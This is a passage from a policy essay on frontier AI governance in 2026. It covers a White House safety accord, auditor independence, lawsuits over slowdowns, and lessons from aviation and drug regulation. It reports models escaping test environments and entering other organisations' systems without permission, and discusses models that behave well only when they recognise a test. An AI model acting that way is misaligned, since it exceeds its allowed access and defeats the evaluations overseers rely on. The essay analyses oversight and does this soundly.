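On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI. The text is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

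1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training as well as in use. They should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
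4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may advance. The layers could make such a limit easier to enforce later, because an auditor who can see a company's training runs can also see whether it is keeping a promise to wait. The signatories accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

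For now, nobody can punish a company that ignores the safety commitments major AI developers reached with the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism, and it was Trump who called the commitments "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, has the same weakness.

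The accord also leaves open who counts as independent. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that a company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that the main risks fall outside it. Her firm sells AI assessments, so she would profit from stricter requirements, but Boeing's employees felt undue pressure in a position much like that of such auditors. On 4 December the White House said the companies would set minimum standards by 31 January 2027 and hire outside auditors, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027*, 2026). If those standards specify who may audit whom, they will close part of the gap.

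### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm from AI more likely, and he thinks Amodei is sincere. But he argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that the industry should not design its own regulation. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks have these supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

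He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees they work beside, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from people with a stake in it. He expects a relationship like the one between the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and Enron, the energy company whose books Andersen approved before Enron collapsed.

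Amodei's November principles partly address this, because they would require evaluators and let licensed testers stop a training run. But they leave open who pays, and they come from the head of a company that the law would govern.

Karpf thinks all the September proposals benefit Anthropic. A law requiring tests that Anthropic already runs would cost it less than its rivals, and a speed limit favors whichever company is ahead. He adds that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after a sale that raised $81 billion. When the company announced its delay 11 days later, the shares rose about 7 percent.

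That rise could be evidence that trust is an asset or only that the announcement was good marketing. One morning's trading isn't enough to tell which, especially after a weekend of rumours about a breakthrough in codebreaking at Anthropic. The steps themselves are more informative. Asking for a law that binds everyone is consistent with self-interest, but unilaterally giving up six weeks is harder to explain that way, unless the company expects to gain more in reputation than it loses in time.

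Other critics think Anthropic is doing far too little. Häggström wants it to stop altogether, whatever its competitors do, and to use the decision to warn the public. More than 100 protesters outside its offices on the day of the share sale called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects to Anthropic's strategy. Amodei hopes that a careful company in the lead will draw others into a "race to the top" on safety. Mowshowitz replies that such a company also draws them into a faster race for capability, and that a company in second place could still set a good example.

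Mowshowitz does agree with Amodei on two legal points that bear on the earlier history. Both want states to remain free to pass stricter rules than Congress does, and both want companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they followed every regulation. Without that liability, a company has little reason to fix a danger the rules don't cover.

### The lead over China

These estimates support the fear of losing to China. If slowing down delayed American models by the year or two that Amodei mentions, and Chinese models are 6 to 12 months behind, Chinese developers would catch up or take the lead before the delay ended. The United States could therefore slow down for that long without losing its lead only if China slowed down too or the lead grew. Amodei wants both, and supports tighter controls on exports to China to widen the lead.

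The diplomatic half of this looks difficult. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump refused soon after a summit with Xi Jinping, although Amodei credits the White House with steps toward a hotline the two countries can use to report incidents. A hotline would not limit how fast either country develops AI, but it might still be useful if an AI system from one attacked computers in the other. Without it, the victim could mistake an accident for a deliberate attack, as American commanders might have done if a bomber had crashed into the radar station at Thule.

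### Resilience instead of a speed limit

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) reject both the expectation that superintelligence will soon remake society and the case for keeping things as they are. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they predict that AI's abilities will keep improving quickly but its effects will arrive more slowly, because people and organisations take time to change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They want institutions to reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

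This is close to Wildavsky's position, but it puts more trust in institutions. The thousands of unfixed software flaws support it, since a society that could fix them quickly would have less to fear from the next model, whoever built it. Resilience also doesn't depend on China's cooperation or on anyone's promise to wait. It works less well against harm that spreads faster than people can respond, which is the kind Amodei describes. The two approaches are compatible, and a slower pace would give institutions more time to adapt, if they used that time.

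### Sued for slowing down and for not stopping

On 18 September 2026, less than a week after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

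The suit identifies a real problem, because an agreement between two firms to sell worse products harms their customers equally whether the motive is safety or profit. A law that set the pace of development would avoid this problem, since the companies would not be making an agreement. Without such a law, regulators could say in advance which kinds of cooperation they will tolerate. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed such guidance.

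In November, several nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued five AI companies. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Whatever the courts decide, the suit gives executives a reason to say less in public about the dangers they see. That would be a loss, since outsiders learn about many of those dangers only from the companies.

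### Counting accidents when the product keeps changing

Aviation regulators could relax the limit on twin-engine flights because they knew how many hours each type of engine had run and how often it had failed. AI developers have begun to publish their failures. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got out of a test environment, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino, and Meta and OpenAI have reported incidents of their own. But readers can't judge the failure rate without also knowing the number of tests, because four cases would be alarming in a thousand tests but a low rate in a hundred million.

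Failure rates are much easier to measure for AI than for nuclear power, because a developer can run the same model millions of times. Nuclear power has accumulated only about 20,000 reactor-years. If n independent trials produce no failure, the true failure rate is very probably below 3/n, so three million clean runs would suggest a rate below one in a million. Whether that is low enough depends on how much people use the model. If its agents carried out a billion tasks a day (an invented figure), one in a million would mean 1,000 failures a day. The method also doesn't work for a catastrophe that could happen only once.

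Pilots began to report near misses in large numbers only when NASA, which couldn't punish them, took over the scheme. AI companies have less protection than those pilots. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the agent incident, and companies that see a competitor sued may be slower to disclose their own incidents. Amodei's proposal to make disclosure compulsory would help, but companies can't disclose problems they haven't looked for.

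An AI model's safety record also goes out of date quickly. The aircraft engines used over the ocean were the same ones that had proved reliable over land, but OpenAI planned to release one model in October and released a different one in November. A year of safe use of either would be only weak evidence about the safety of a successor with new abilities. Regulators would need to know which properties carry over from one model to the next, and no one has shown this the way engineers can for two versions of an engine.

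Frequent replacement has benefits too. Airlines have until 2029 to update older 737 MAX aircraft, whereas a company that runs a model on its own computers can correct it for every customer at once. Developers also start new projects often, which gives them many chances to apply a new rule before work begins, when it costs least. Anthropic put off its training run before it started, while American reactor builders in the 1970s had to stop with thousands of workers already on the site.

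### Failures that spread and tests that a model can recognise

Most AI failures, like those of a household appliance, harm few people. A chatbot that gives a customer bad advice harms only that customer, and trial and error works well enough for this kind of product. But every copy of a model has the same weights and therefore the same hidden flaws, so a thousand copies checking one another's work may catch no more errors than two inspectors who trained together.

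If a model fails, a company can withdraw it much as a manufacturer withdraws a drug, provided the model runs only on the company's own computers. It can't withdraw stolen weights, or a model that has installed itself on other people's machines. Better security can therefore substitute for some delay, and Anthropic's six weeks are partly meant to make a later recall possible.

Testing carries over less well to AI. A drug company knows before a trial starts what result the FDA will want, and an aircraft maker knows what load the wing must bear. AI alignment has no such standard, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for failing one it had set itself. Pills and wings also don't behave differently because they are being tested. The nearest precedent is the Comet, whose test section was unintentionally stronger than the cabins in service. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test creates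 the same problem, and better test results could then mean that d has fallen.

That makes gradual release more important for AI than for drugs, as Gans would expect, because some flaws will appear only in real use. It also makes gradual release more dangerous if the flaw spreads.

### Few producers, and danger before anything is sold

AI is well placed for an agreement in one respect, because the main parties, five developers and the dominant chip maker, are few enough to negotiate directly. Most of the biologists who could have broken the 1974 moratorium also knew one another, but unlike the AI companies, they had little money at stake.

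Any given ability is also limited to a small number of developers only temporarily. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, which implies that a typical leading developer would have matched it by about November. After that, cheaper methods let still more developers match it. An agreement among the leaders can delay the first appearance of a dangerous ability, but it can't keep that ability among a few companies for long. Nuclear weapons are different, because a country still needs uranium or plutonium, and decades of progress elsewhere haven't made either easy to get.

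The largest mismatch is in timing. Regulators of medicines and aircraft put their main check before sale, because a drug in storage harms nobody. Several of the AI incidents of 2026 happened during testing, before the public had the model. A developer that holds back a release can also keep using the model internally, where it may help to build a more capable one. A check at release would miss both dangers. Amodei's principles therefore cover training and internal use, and the first layer of the White House accord at least calls for companies to monitor models during training.

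The closest precedent is research on dangerous viruses, where the most feared accident happens in the laboratory. Poor records of human error left American officials unable to estimate the risk of such an accident, even after a three-year pause. AI developers can record every action their agents take, so they could have far better records if they kept them all, counted uneventful runs as well as incidents, and let outsiders see both.
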